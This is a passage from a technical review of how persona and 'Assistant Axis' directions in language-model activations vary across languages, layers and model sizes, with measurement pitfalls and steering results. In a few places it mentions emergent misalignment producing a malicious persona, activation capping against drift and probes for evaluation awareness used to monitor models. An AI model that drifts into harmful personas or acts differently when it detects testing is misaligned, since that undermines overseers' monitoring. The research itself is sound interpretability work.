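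Even the order of characters along the line depends on which features are compared. By tone and concept features, Gemma's Assistant was closest to Jane the teacher, and at layer 22 it was farthest from the robot. But the robot had the strongest Assistant-inducing features. The results differ because the Assistant talks like a kind teacher but describes itself as a machine.

These findings bear on size because the models are small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models Lu and colleagues studied, and the contrast between the Assistant and role-play is already strong. In Llama, one feature was active in none of the single-turn Assistant samples and in 99.8% to 100% of the role-play samples. Danilov and colleagues selected this feature partly for its clean split, so it overstates the separation a little. Still, if the Assistant and a talking dog are already almost perfectly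 separable in an 8-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model has little room to improve, and a study using such easy characters would probably find no trend. A fair test probably needs harder contrasts, such as Jane. A second immersion feature in Gemma was active in only 45% of her samples, against at least 97% for the other three personas.

Llama, the larger model, has the cleaner split, but size may not be the reason, because the two models come from different developers and Llama's autoencoder had twice as many features as Gemma's. Llama's advantage also disappeared in longer conversations. Over ten turns with an emotional user, its immersion feature started at zero and reached the usual role-play level by the fourth turn, while Gemma's was high from the start. That experiment used only 12 conversations per model, which Danilov and colleagues had chosen because they triggered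 immersion in Gemma.

### The same model in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues measured how far the axis moves between languages within the same model. The average cosine with Qwen's English axis was 0.846 for languages with a lot of text on the web, 0.777 for the middle group and 0.577 for the languages with the least. Noise was higher for the last group, but not by enough to explain the drop. Two independent runs in Swahili, the language with the lowest cosine, produced axes with a cosine of 0.886 with each other.

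The difference extends beyond how the model plays characters to the default Assistant, whose activations resembled the English ones less in languages with less text. Yoo and colleagues projected each language's default state onto the English axis and compared it with the floor that Lu and colleagues had set for activation capping. Only English was above the floor, so in the other 30 languages capping would have changed the model's activations even when it was behaving as the default Assistant.

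Chinese was an exception. It has a lot of text on the web, but its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one and was the longest of the 31. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may include a rule-following component, since Qwen models avoid some political topics in Chinese. If so, part of the axis's extra length reflects rule-following rather than a better-defined character.

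The choice of method also affects comparisons between languages. With persona vectors instead of axes, the average cosine with English rose from 0.577 to 0.713 in the languages with the least text. The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences between languages looked smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the study's prompts and no native speakers checked them, so poor translations may account for part of the effect in the rarer languages.

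### Where in the network personas diverge

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers where personas differ most in Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 14 personas, defined by personality traits, political views or ethical theories. For each persona, they gave the models 300 statements that fitted it and 300 that didn't, kept the activation of each statement's last token, and measured how well the two sets of activations separated after principal component analysis.

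The large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers. One measure was the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. For the five personality traits in Llama, it rose from 0.50–0.64 in layer 1 to about 0.80 in the last layer. The layer 1 scores are suspiciously high for so early in the network, which suggests that the statements differed partly in wording.

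Lu and colleagues used the middle layer, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Cintas and colleagues' result. Lu and colleagues had models write as characters, whereas Cintas and colleagues had them read statements. The best layer for telling personas apart also may not be the best for controlling them. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which steering was most effective in a narrow band of central layers and had almost no effect in late ones, and Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of Gemma's 34 for a similar reason. Like Cintas and colleagues, Danilov and colleagues found that characters become more distinct in deeper layers. The Assistant and all four personas shared 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22.

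### Do persona directions form one space?

If all persona directions lie in one space with a few dimensions, then "the" assistant direction is at least well defined as a position in that space. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for such a space promising but limited, because it rests mainly on the work of Lu and colleagues.

Some newer work supports the idea of shared structure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a persona subspace spanning medicine, finance, sports and code in one instruction-tuned model, with style and topic as controls. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), eight persona vectors, including a solver, a verifier and a planner, had an effective rank of 1.85 to 3.74, depending on the model. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry comparable variance, so the eight vectors overlapped heavily.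 Some overlap is to be expected, since solving and verifying are similar activities.

*PersonaManifold* (2026) instead describes persona activations as lying on a curved surface, whose dimension it estimates at between 15 and 23 in all three models tested. Professional personas such as doctors and engineers formed dense clusters, while fictional characters lay in regions that curve the other way. On a curved surface, a single straight direction is an average over many local ones. It might separate the Assistant very well from a wizard but hardly at all from a doctor.

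Each of these studies counts something different, so their numbers of dimensions don't contradict one another. Lu and colleagues counted the components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, so their counts depend on the threshold. Comparing their results with the 15 to 23 dimensions in *PersonaManifold*, whose models include an 8-billion-parameter Llama, doesn't show that persona space gets simpler as models grow.

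Researchers also disagree about whether the space has gaps. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that it contains stable regions that a model tends to settle into, with the Assistant in one and a broadly malicious persona in another, though they admit that the evidence is partial. If they are right, a more distinct Assistant might mean that fewer responses fall between regions. Researchers could see this in the full distribution of scores but not in a difference of means.

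### What a comparison across sizes must hold fixed

The list of roles, the kind of contrast and the language all have to be the same for every model. A list full of teachers and consultants would put the other personas closer to the Assistant than a list full of dogs and ghosts, and contrasting the Assistant with story characters would measure something else. English is the obvious choice of language, but adding a second would show whether a trend holds for the Assistant in general or only in English.

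A comparison should use only the tokens of the model's responses, because an average over the whole conversation would mix the model and the user. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B with a conversation in which the model drifts into claiming to be conscious. When they capped its activations only while it was writing, its replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, but its activations while reading the user's messages hardly changed. They think the model uses the same direction to represent the user during those turns.

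Models of different sizes are better compared at the same fraction of their depth than at the same layer number. Layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but only a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one. Because the representations of different personas diverge with depth, using layer 16 in both would make the personas look less distinct in the larger model. Measuring every layer is better still, since the relative depth at which personas diverge may change with model size.

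The method should be the same at every model size, including the judge and the number of responses. Subtracting means is simplest because it has nothing to tune. Running a probe on the same responses would then show whether a trend depends on the method. If the probe improves with size and the difference of means doesn't, larger models hold more information about who is speaking, but not along the direction that most researchers call the Assistant Axis.

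## Measuring separation in models of different width

Even if the roles, questions and method are the same for every model, comparing models of different sizes requires a measure of how distinct the Assistant is. Most of the obvious measures change with the width of the residual stream, even when the personas stay the same. A researcher who overlooked this could report a trend with model size that would appear for almost any two groups of responses.

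### The candidate measures

Let m_A be the mean activation of the Assistant's responses and m_P the mean activation of other personas' responses. The simplest measure is the distance between them, where the bars stand for the length of a vector:

D = ‖m_A − m_P‖

This is the axis length that Yoo and colleagues compared between languages. It doesn't depend on scatter, so it is 5 in both of the earlier toy models, even though the groups are tight in one and overlap in the other.

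The standardised difference, written d′, divides the gap by the scatter. If s_A and s_P are the standard deviations of the two groups' scores on the assistant direction, then

d′ = (mean Assistant score − mean persona score) / √((s_A² + s_P²) / 2)

This gives about 7.1 for the tight groups and 1.4 for the overlapping ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, it follows directly from d′:

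AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98.

Cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), is nearly useless for comparing m_A with m_P directly, because activations in the same model usually share a large component. If that component has length 100 and the two means differ by 5 at right angles to it, their cosine is above 0.998, however well the groups separate. Cosine similarity is more useful for comparing two directions.

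Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio that needs no projection:

SNR = ‖m₊ − m₋‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

The signs mark the two groups, and tr Σ is a group's variance summed over all coordinates. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed this ratio on 38 datasets, 26 of them about personas, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Within each model, the ratio correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with how strongly steering shifted the model's preference between two answers. Separation is therefore somewhat relevant to statement (c), that steering controls behaviour more cleanly, at least for multiple-choice questions. They did not test whether better separation causes better steering or whether the steered text stays fluent.

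Statement (b), about the share of variation between personas, needs a different kind of measure. If C is the covariance matrix of the role vectors and u is the assistant direction with length 1, the share is

share = uᵀCu / tr C

The numerator is the role vectors' variance along u, and the denominator is their total variance.

The participation ratio measures how many directions carry the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components,

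PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten components with equal variance give a PR of 10. The four-role example in the explanation of principal component analysis had variances of 9 and 1, which give a PR of 100/82, or about 1.2.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used this measure to test whether training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, also makes its personas less distinct. They gave 1,000 persona descriptions to Qwen3-235B and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. At the final layer, the participation ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code. About 7 percentage points of that drop remained after subtracting the effect of training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point.

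They measured only one model size, so the result can't show a trend across sizes. The participation ratio, like the first principal component, depends only on how the prompted personas differ from one another, so it can't show how distinct the Assistant is.

### What width does by itself

The examples use the widths of two models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, 896 for the half-billion-parameter model and 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

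Cosines between random directions cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the model's width, which gives 0.033 at width 896 and 0.014 at width 5,120. A cosine of 0.1 between two persona directions is about 3 standard deviations from 0 in the narrower model and 7 in the wider one. If a researcher found that persona directions were closer to perpendicular in larger models, the greater width alone could be the reason.

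Distances have the opposite problem. The mean of a finite sample always misses the true mean by a little in every coordinate, and a wider model has more coordinates in which to miss. If each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the two groups contain n₁ and n₂ responses, the expected squared distance between the sample means is

E[D²] = (true distance)² + dσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

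With 1,200 responses on each side, as in the work of Lu and colleagues, the added term is 1.5σ² at width 896 and 8.5σ² at width 5,120, so two samples from the same distribution would appear 2.4 times as far apart in the wider model. One remedy is to split the responses into two halves, compute the vector from m_P to m_A in each half, and take the dot product of the two vectors. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average the dot product equals the true squared distance.

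The same noise can reduce the measured share of variance along the assistant direction. Suppose that in both models the true role vectors have a total variance of 10σ², of which 4σ², or 40%, lies along that direction. Averaging over 1,200 responses leaves noise with variance σ²/1,200 in each coordinate of every role vector. This adds 0.75σ² to the total in the narrow model and 4.3σ² in the wide one, and almost none of it lies along the assistant direction. The measured share is then 37% in the narrow model and 28% in the wide one, so statement (b) looks false even though the true shares are equal.

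Width can also raise d′ and AUROC. Suppose the Assistant's mean differs from the other personas' mean by 0.05σ in every coordinate, again with independent noise. This shift is too small to tell who is speaking from any single coordinate, but the best direction combines all d coordinates, so d′ is 0.05√d.

| Measure, for a shift of 0.05σ per coordinate | Width 896 | Width 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
| True distance between means | 1.5σ | 3.6σ |
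| Typical measured distance, 1,200 responses a side | 1.9σ | 4.6σ |
| d′ | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| True SNR, as Bhattarai and Alhanai define it | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |

The gain in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.99 is real. A probe used to monitor the model would make far fewer mistakes at width 5,120 because it combines weak signals from more coordinates. But the gain isn't specific to the Assistant. A pirate direction with the same shift per coordinate would improve by exactly as much, so a test of statement (d) needs other personas as a baseline. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could benefit from width in the same way.

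The trace-based SNR stays constant because its numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to width. This makes it useful alongside d′. If d′ rises with model size and the SNR doesn't, the rise may only be due to the larger model having more coordinates.

All this assumes that the shift is present in every coordinate. If the total distance between the means were 1.5σ at both widths, d′ would be 1.5 in both models and the SNR would be nearly six times lower in the wide one. No general law determines which assumption is closer to the truth, so finding out requires measurements.

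Scoring a direction on the same responses used to compute it can also show separation where none exists. Suppose the two groups have identical distributions, and a researcher computes the difference of means from 1,200 responses per group and then scores those same responses on it. The direction partly fits chance differences in the sample, so the expected AUROC is about 0.81 at width 896 and 0.98 at width 5,120. On new responses, it would be 0.5 at both widths. Held-out responses are important in any such study, but a comparison across widths is especially misleading without them because the inflation grows with width.

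### Correlated activations

Independent noise is a convenient assumption, and it overstates the gain from width. Suppose the noise in every pair of coordinates has a correlation of just 0.01, and the Assistant's mean is still higher by 0.05σ in each coordinate. Then the equal-weight direction used above gives

d′ = 0.05√d / √(1 + 0.01(d − 1))

This is 0.47 at width 896 and 0.50 at width 5,120. It can't exceed 0.5 at any width, because the noise that the coordinates share doesn't average out.

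However, if the shift is upwards in half the coordinates and downwards in the other half, the shared noise cancels in the projection and d′ returns to about 1.5 and 3.6. The effect of correlation therefore depends on how much of the noise lies along the assistant direction. A trained probe can partly avoid noise that the difference of means can't.

Real activations appear to behave more like the correlated case than the independent one. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured participation ratios in models between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions wide. For each of 224 short prompts, Guda took the activation at the last token, removed the part that pointed towards the predicted next token, and then removed the few directions along which the prompts varied most. The remainder still covers thousands of dimensions. If its coordinates had varied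 independently, its participation ratio would have been around 210, close to the number of prompts, but in the ten instruction-tuned models it was between 33 and 65.

It also didn't rise with width:

| Family | Smaller model: width, PR | Larger model: width, PR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9B and 27B | 3,584, 34.0 | 4,608, 33.0 |
| Llama, 8B and 70B | 4,096, 40.0 | 8,192, 36.0 |
| Qwen, 14B and 72B | 5,120, 45.7 | 8,192, 42.5 |
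| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 2,880, 48.2 | 2,880, 64.7 |

The participation ratio fell slightly in the three families whose width increased, but by less than it varied between layers. It rose clearly only between OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which have the same width. Guda also cites earlier work on Meta's OPT models, in which the intrinsic dimension stayed near 10 as the width increased from 1,024 to 4,096.

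If the variation within each group of responses behaves similarly, most of the gain from 1.5 to 3.6 in the worked example would disappear. This is an inference, because Guda measured variation between prompts, most of them versions of the same few questions, rather than between responses given in character.

*Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports a controlled experiment with small Llama-style models that varied only the width, keeping depth, training text and the number of tokens fixed. As the width rose from 512 to 3,072, an effective dimension computed from activations and their gradients rose from about 3 or 4 to about 9 or 10. This design isolates width much better than a comparison of released models. But the dimension grew less than threefold while the width grew sixfold, and because the dimension depends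 on gradients, it doesn't directly measure noise in the activations.

Correlation also raises the cosines expected by chance. For random vectors with the same covariance as a model's activations, the typical cosine is about 1/√PR, not 1/√d. With a participation ratio of 40, that is 0.16 at any width, and higher if the leading directions are left in. A cosine of 0.1 between two persona directions would then be unremarkable in a model of any size. The cosines above 0.60 that Lu and colleagues found between the Assistant Axis and the first principal component are well above 0.16. Shuffling the labels on real responses and recomputing the directions and their cosines would give a better baseline than either formula.

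### The capacity argument for sharper directions

Greater width could improve separation by reducing interference between concepts, as well as by adding up more coordinates. A model with few dimensions has to store many concepts in them, and concepts that share dimensions interfere with one another. A wider model has more room, so its assistant direction might overlap less with other concepts.

The argument comes from the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. Each network had to compress a list of n features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then recover the original:

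x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a learned constant. When each feature was active only rarely, the network learned more features than it had dimensions. For instance, it fitted five features into two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon. The cost is interference, which for feature i is

Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)², summed over all the other features j

Here Wⱼ is the direction of feature j and Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. Interference is 0 if feature i is perpendicular to all the others. If it reaches 1, some group of other features can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i does.

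Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, worked out how this depends on width. When ν unit vectors share d dimensions and ν is larger than d, the largest overlap between any two of them has a lower bound:

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((ν − d) / (d(ν − 1)))

For 100,000 features, the bound is 0.033 at width d = 896 and 0.014 at d = 5,120, almost the same as 1/√d. If the features are spread out as well as possible, the squared overlap between two features, and therefore their interference, falls in proportion to 1/d.

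The smaller random overlap between features in wider models could make the assistant direction much more distinct. Suppose one feature marks the Assistant, with strength 1 in Assistant responses and 0 in others. Each response also has a different set of 100 other active features, each with strength 1 and a random overlap with the assistant direction of about 1/√d, where d is the model's width. Together, these features add noise to the score with a standard deviation of √(100/d), which is 0.33 at width 896 and 0.14 at width 5,120. So d′ rises from 3.0 to 7.2. But if the number of active features grew in proportion to width, the noise would stay the same and d′ would not increase.

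Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, as predicted, in four families of real models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. However, they measured the output vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the analysis didn't cover intermediate layers, where researchers look for the Assistant. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

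Width also grows much more slowly than the parameter count. Llama 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 8B but is only twice as wide, so the typical overlap should fall by about 30%. Liu and colleagues note that beyond 70 billion parameters, developers seem to have increased depth more than width. Some larger models are even narrower than smaller ones. The Qwen3-235B model that Costa and Vicente tested has a width of 4,096, which is less than that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen in Guda's study. If the capacity argument is right, the larger of these two models should show no improvement over the smaller.

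### Does the argument favour the Assistant?

Even if interference falls with width, the Assistant direction may not become much more distinct. In the toy networks, the most important features were the last to go into superposition. They had dedicated dimensions, while the less important ones shared dimensions. Liu and colleagues similarly found that the most frequent features were nearly perpendicular to one another and the rare ones overlapped more.

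The Assistant is presumably among the most important characters in a chat model, since post-training consists largely of examples of how it should respond. Even a fairly small model should therefore represent it cleanly, while a clean representation of a leviathan or a hermit might require a larger model. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) makes a similar prediction about facts. It proposes that a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal exceeds an interference floor of about 1/√d. Facts about common topics have stronger signals, so smaller models can recall them. Applied to personas, this reasoning supports statement (a), that the groups separate better, but counts against statement (d), that the Assistant gains more than other characters do.

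Results about features are only weak evidence about personas, because the Assistant Axis contrasts the Assistant with the average of hundreds of characters, and Danilov and colleagues found several features involved in the Assistant's behaviour. The axis could also get sharper because the other characters have become clearer.

Extra width may not lower interference. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. A larger language model might similarly use its extra dimensions to represent finer distinctions, such as those between kinds of hermit, without reducing interference among the features a smaller model already represents.

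Some overlap also reflects a real relationship. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where features share dimensions for lack of space, from structural interference, where they share dimensions because the concepts are related. Its example is a model that represents rock, paper and scissors in one group of shared dimensions, and heads and tails in another. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use such overlaps to encode relations, so they aren't optimized to make important features perpendicular. The Assistant and a consultant have a lot in common, so there is no obvious reason for their directions to overlap less in a wider model. Extra width should mainly reduce incidental overlaps, such as one between the Assistant and a feature for French cookery.

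The harm from an overlap also depends on how often and how strongly the features are active together, as *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues from its analysis of sparse autoencoders. Suppose a feature for formal language has a cosine of 0.1 with the assistant direction. If its strength is 10 in every response, it adds 1 to every score and doesn't change the gap between the groups. If its strength varies between 0 and 10 across responses, it adds scatter of up to 1, which is a lot if the gap is also 1. The cosine is the same in both cases, so geometry alone can't distinguish them.

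Bhattarai and Alhanai's synthetic experiment is the most direct test of the link between overlap and separation. They built artificial activations from one target feature and many background features, at widths from 512 to 5,120, and varied the largest overlap allowed between any two features. Across 6,000 runs, the SNR had almost no correlation with that overlap (−0.01), a somewhat stronger one with the number of background features active at once (−0.33), and a strong one with how well the difference of means lined up with the true target feature (0.91). The data were artificial, and the typical overlap between features could matter more than the largest. Still, the result weakens the case for equating less crowded features with better separation.

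### Saturation, choice of layer and activation size

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it changes little once two groups are well separated. Raising d′ from 1 to 2 adds 0.16 to AUROC, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.002. With contrasts as easy as the Assistant against a talking dog, a plot of AUROC against model size could therefore be flat even if the groups kept moving apart. Reporting d′ as well helps, but only partly, because d′ summarises each group by its mean and spread and can be high even when a small cluster of Assistant responses has taken on a character's persona. Harder contrasts, such as the Assistant against a teacher, make AUROC informative again, and AUROC is also closer than d′ to what a person monitoring the model cares about.

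Reporting the best result after measuring every layer can favour deeper models, because more layers give more chances of a high estimate by luck. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.90 at every layer and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, about what 100 responses per group would give. If the errors were independent, the best of 24 layers would average 0.94 and the best of 80 would average 0.95. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller, but it always favours the claim that separation increases with model size. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer with one set of responses and measuring separation with another, or by fixing a relative depth in advance.

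The best layer for measurement may still differ from the best layer for steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared the layer where steering worked best on average with the layer where the SNR best predicted steering. These layers were close together in the Gemma and Llama models but farther apart in the Qwen models.

Activation sizes vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. A distance of 5 between two means could therefore be large in one model and negligible in another. Multiplying all of a model's activations by a constant changes D but not d′, AUROC, the SNR or the participation ratio, so they are safer than D for comparing models.

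They don't fully solve the problem, because the large values are often confined to a few coordinates. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there, while models without them needed hundreds. A participation ratio close to 1 may therefore reflect a couple of extreme coordinates rather than anything about personas. Such coordinates can also distort the assistant direction. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the rest have 1, the means of two groups of 1,200 responses will typically differ by about 41 in that coordinate by chance. The true distance in the worked example was at most 3.6, so the difference of means would point almost entirely along the noisy coordinate. Dividing every coordinate by its within-group standard deviation before computing the direction prevents this.

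For locating a particular persona, a measure without units is available from Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They took the mean activations under prompts that encourage a trait (h), discourage it (l) or do neither (n), and computed

coefficient = (n − l) · (h − l) / ‖h − l‖²

The coefficient is 0 if the neutral prompt gives the same projection as the discouraging one, and 1 if it matches the encouraging one. The study used it in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and didn't compare sizes. With the average role vector at 0 and the default Assistant at 1, the same formula could show whether the consultant role moves away from the Assistant as models grow, even if activations are hundreds of times larger in one model than in another. It can't measure how well the role and Assistant responses separate, because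 their means are always 0 and 1, however much the individual responses overlap.

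## Persona directions and steering compared across model sizes

No published study appears to have measured the Assistant Axis at several sizes of one model family. The closest evidence comes from other persona directions, which researchers have compared in models with 0.5 billion to 90 billion parameters, and from related behaviour in models with up to 671 billion parameters.

This evidence covers geometry (how far apart the activations of different personas lie), the effect of steering, and behaviour without steering. A trend in one need not appear in the others. For instance, Lu and colleagues found that steering along the first principal component worked as well as steering along the Assistant Axis, even though the two directions overlap only partly. Steering effects are also hard to compare across model sizes because a larger model writes better, so it may portray a trait more convincingly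 under the same steering even if its direction for that trait is no more distinct.

### Distances between personas

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes among the studies here that measure geometry. It tests whether language models can stand in for different kinds of survey respondent. The researchers described imaginary people by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. A model answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes in the role of each person, and the researchers averaged its final-layer activations to get one vector per persona. The table gives the average distance between pairs of these vectors.

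| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.1 | 3.2 | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B, chat | 7.8 | 3.6 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.1 | 6.0 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, chat | 14.4 | 5.9 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.2 | 5.8 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, chat | 14.2 | 6.4 | 55% |

Personas described only by age and gender lie 1.8 times as far apart in the 72-billion-parameter chat model as in the 8-billion one. These are raw distances, which depend on model width and activation size, so the increase does not by itself show that larger models have sharper personas. The 72B model is twice as wide, which alone would multiply the distances by about 1.4 if the typical difference per coordinate stayed the same. Larger activations could easily account for the rest. The two models also differ in more than size, since the 72B chat model is a vision-language model.

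Another result from the study suggests that the difference between the models is largely one of scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rewrote the same personas in six formats, ranging from 12 to 2,050 tokens, and in every format the distances in the 72B model were between 1.6 and 2.3 times those in the 8B model. One would expect a fairly steady ratio if both models represented the same differences on different scales.

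The last column of the table has no units because it compares each model with itself. Adding detail to the personas reduced the distances between them by 54% to 59% in all three chat models, so this measure hardly changes between 8B and 90B parameters. It changes much more between base and chat models of the same size. Post-training multiplied the distances between the simplest personas by 1.6 to 1.9, about as much as going from 8B to 72B did, but it raised the distances between the most detailed personas by at most 14%. If post-training had only made the activations larger, both distances should have grown by the same factor.

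Bhattacharyya and colleagues also took pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in real surveys, and tested whether the pairs that disagreed most in the surveys also disagreed most when a model played them. On questions about political issues, the correlation between human and model disagreement was 0.26 for the 8B chat model, −0.12 for the 72B and −0.26 for the 90B. Although the personas in the larger models were farther apart in activation space, the differences between their answers on these questions were less like the differences between people.

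None of these personas was the default Assistant, so the distances measure how spread out the other characters are but not how far the Assistant is from them. The distances are mainly relevant to statement (d), that the Assistant stands out more than any other persona, because testing it requires other characters as a baseline.

### How much persona directions overlap

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* uses angles instead of distances, which avoids the problem of units. It reports how much the directions for its eight reasoning personas overlap in each of four models. It also contains two tests of whether the directions are useful:

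- For the match with the text, a separate language model labelled each paragraph of reasoning with one of the eight personas. The researchers then ranked the eight directions by how strongly the paragraph's activations projected onto them. The score is the average of 1/rank for the labelled persona, so it is 1 if that persona always comes first and 0.34 if the order is random.
- For steering, the researchers pushed the model towards or away from particular personas in the paragraphs where this seemed likely to help, and measured the change in accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark.

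| Model | Average cosine distance | Effective rank | Match with the text | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.73 | 3.74 | 0.35 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 0.52 | 2.83 | 0.51 | +2.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 0.58 | 2.68 | 0.54 | −14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano 8B | 0.45 | 1.85 | 0.47 | +4.4 |

The smallest model has the most overlap, which fits the idea that larger models keep personas more distinct. But there is only one small model, and it comes from a different family than the others. The two Qwen-based models have the same size and architecture, and differ mainly in that DeepSeek trained one of them on worked reasoning. Their effective ranks differ by 0.91, which is nearly the difference between the DeepSeek model's and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's. Training can therefore change effective rank about as much as size appears to.

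Qwen2.5 14B had the most distinct persona directions but also the least meaningful ones. They matched the text barely better than chance, and steering along them improved results by less than a point. The Llama model's directions overlapped the most, and it gained the most from steering. So even if persona directions turned out to overlap less in larger models, this would not show that they track personas better.

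*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how 12 small models represent 21 emotions. It reports that anisotropy, the tendency of all a model's activations to point in roughly the same direction, falls as model size increases, and so does the spread of the dissimilarities between pairs of emotions. Each has a rank correlation with size of about −0.88. The paper interprets this trend as larger models telling emotions apart better. The layer where the best emotion direction appeared depended on the model's family rather than its size.

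This is the strongest correlation with size in any of the geometric results, but width may explain some of it. If the dissimilarities are computed from cosines, greater width alone would tend to shrink their spread. All the models are also small, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (a common form of post-training) substantially affected the geometry only in the least developed of them. The trend might therefore reflect how very small models first acquire emotion concepts, and flatten out well before 27 billion parameters.

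### Steering personality at several sizes

*PERSONA* reports the steering result people are most likely to cite as evidence that the assistant direction becomes more distinct with model size. It uses persona vectors for the high and low ends of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Before each reply, the model uses a description of its character and the situation to predict how strongly to push each trait, from −2 to +2. The method then adds the corresponding vectors and steers the reply with the total.

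The test has 800 scenarios. In one, a food-truck owner answers an invitation and should sound overwhelmed. A judge compares each steered reply with the same model's unsteered reply, so a win rate of 50% would mean no overall preference.

| Model | Overall win rate | Trait adherence | Information fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.4% | 84.7% | 61.4% |
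| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 92.2% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 84.9% | 57.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.2% | 74.3% | 48.0% |

*PERSONA* presents the three Qwen2.5 results as confirmation that greater capacity improves control over personality. The rise from 3B to 7B is probably real, but the 2-point rise from 7B to 14B could be chance, because with 800 comparisons each rate near 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Trait adherence rose by only 0.1 points from 7B to 14B. The rest of the table suggests that family and generation matter more than size. Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size but differ by 10 points, which is more than the whole rise within Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B beat every larger model.

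Even the rise from 3B to 7B may have little to do with the vectors. Each model sets its own steering strengths, and a larger model is probably better at recognising that a food-truck owner with a broken generator should sound less composed. It is probably also better at writing a good reply while steered towards nervousness. Giving every model the same strengths for each scenario would remove differences in how well the models set them, but not differences in how well they write under steering.

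The scores for information fidelity, meaning the depth and relevance of a reply, bear more directly on statement (c), which claims that larger models allow *cleaner* control. If that were true, steering should harm a reply's content less as models grow. The win rate on this measure was 61.3%, 61.4% and 59.3% across the three sizes, which gives no sign of improvement.

*Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with steering in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Its steering method, IRIS, changes the activations of individual neurons (units within a layer) rather than using a single direction. It first finds neurons that are active at least 10 percentage points more often when a prompt encourages a trait than when it encourages the opposite. It then raises the activations of those that were most relevant in similar situations. Each neuron adds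 its own fixed vector to the residual stream, so the result resembles ordinary steering spread over many layers.

A judge rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each reply showed a trait. The score for a trait is 6 plus the rating when the method pushes the trait up, minus the rating when the method pushes it down. A score of 6 means the method had no effect, and 10 is the maximum.

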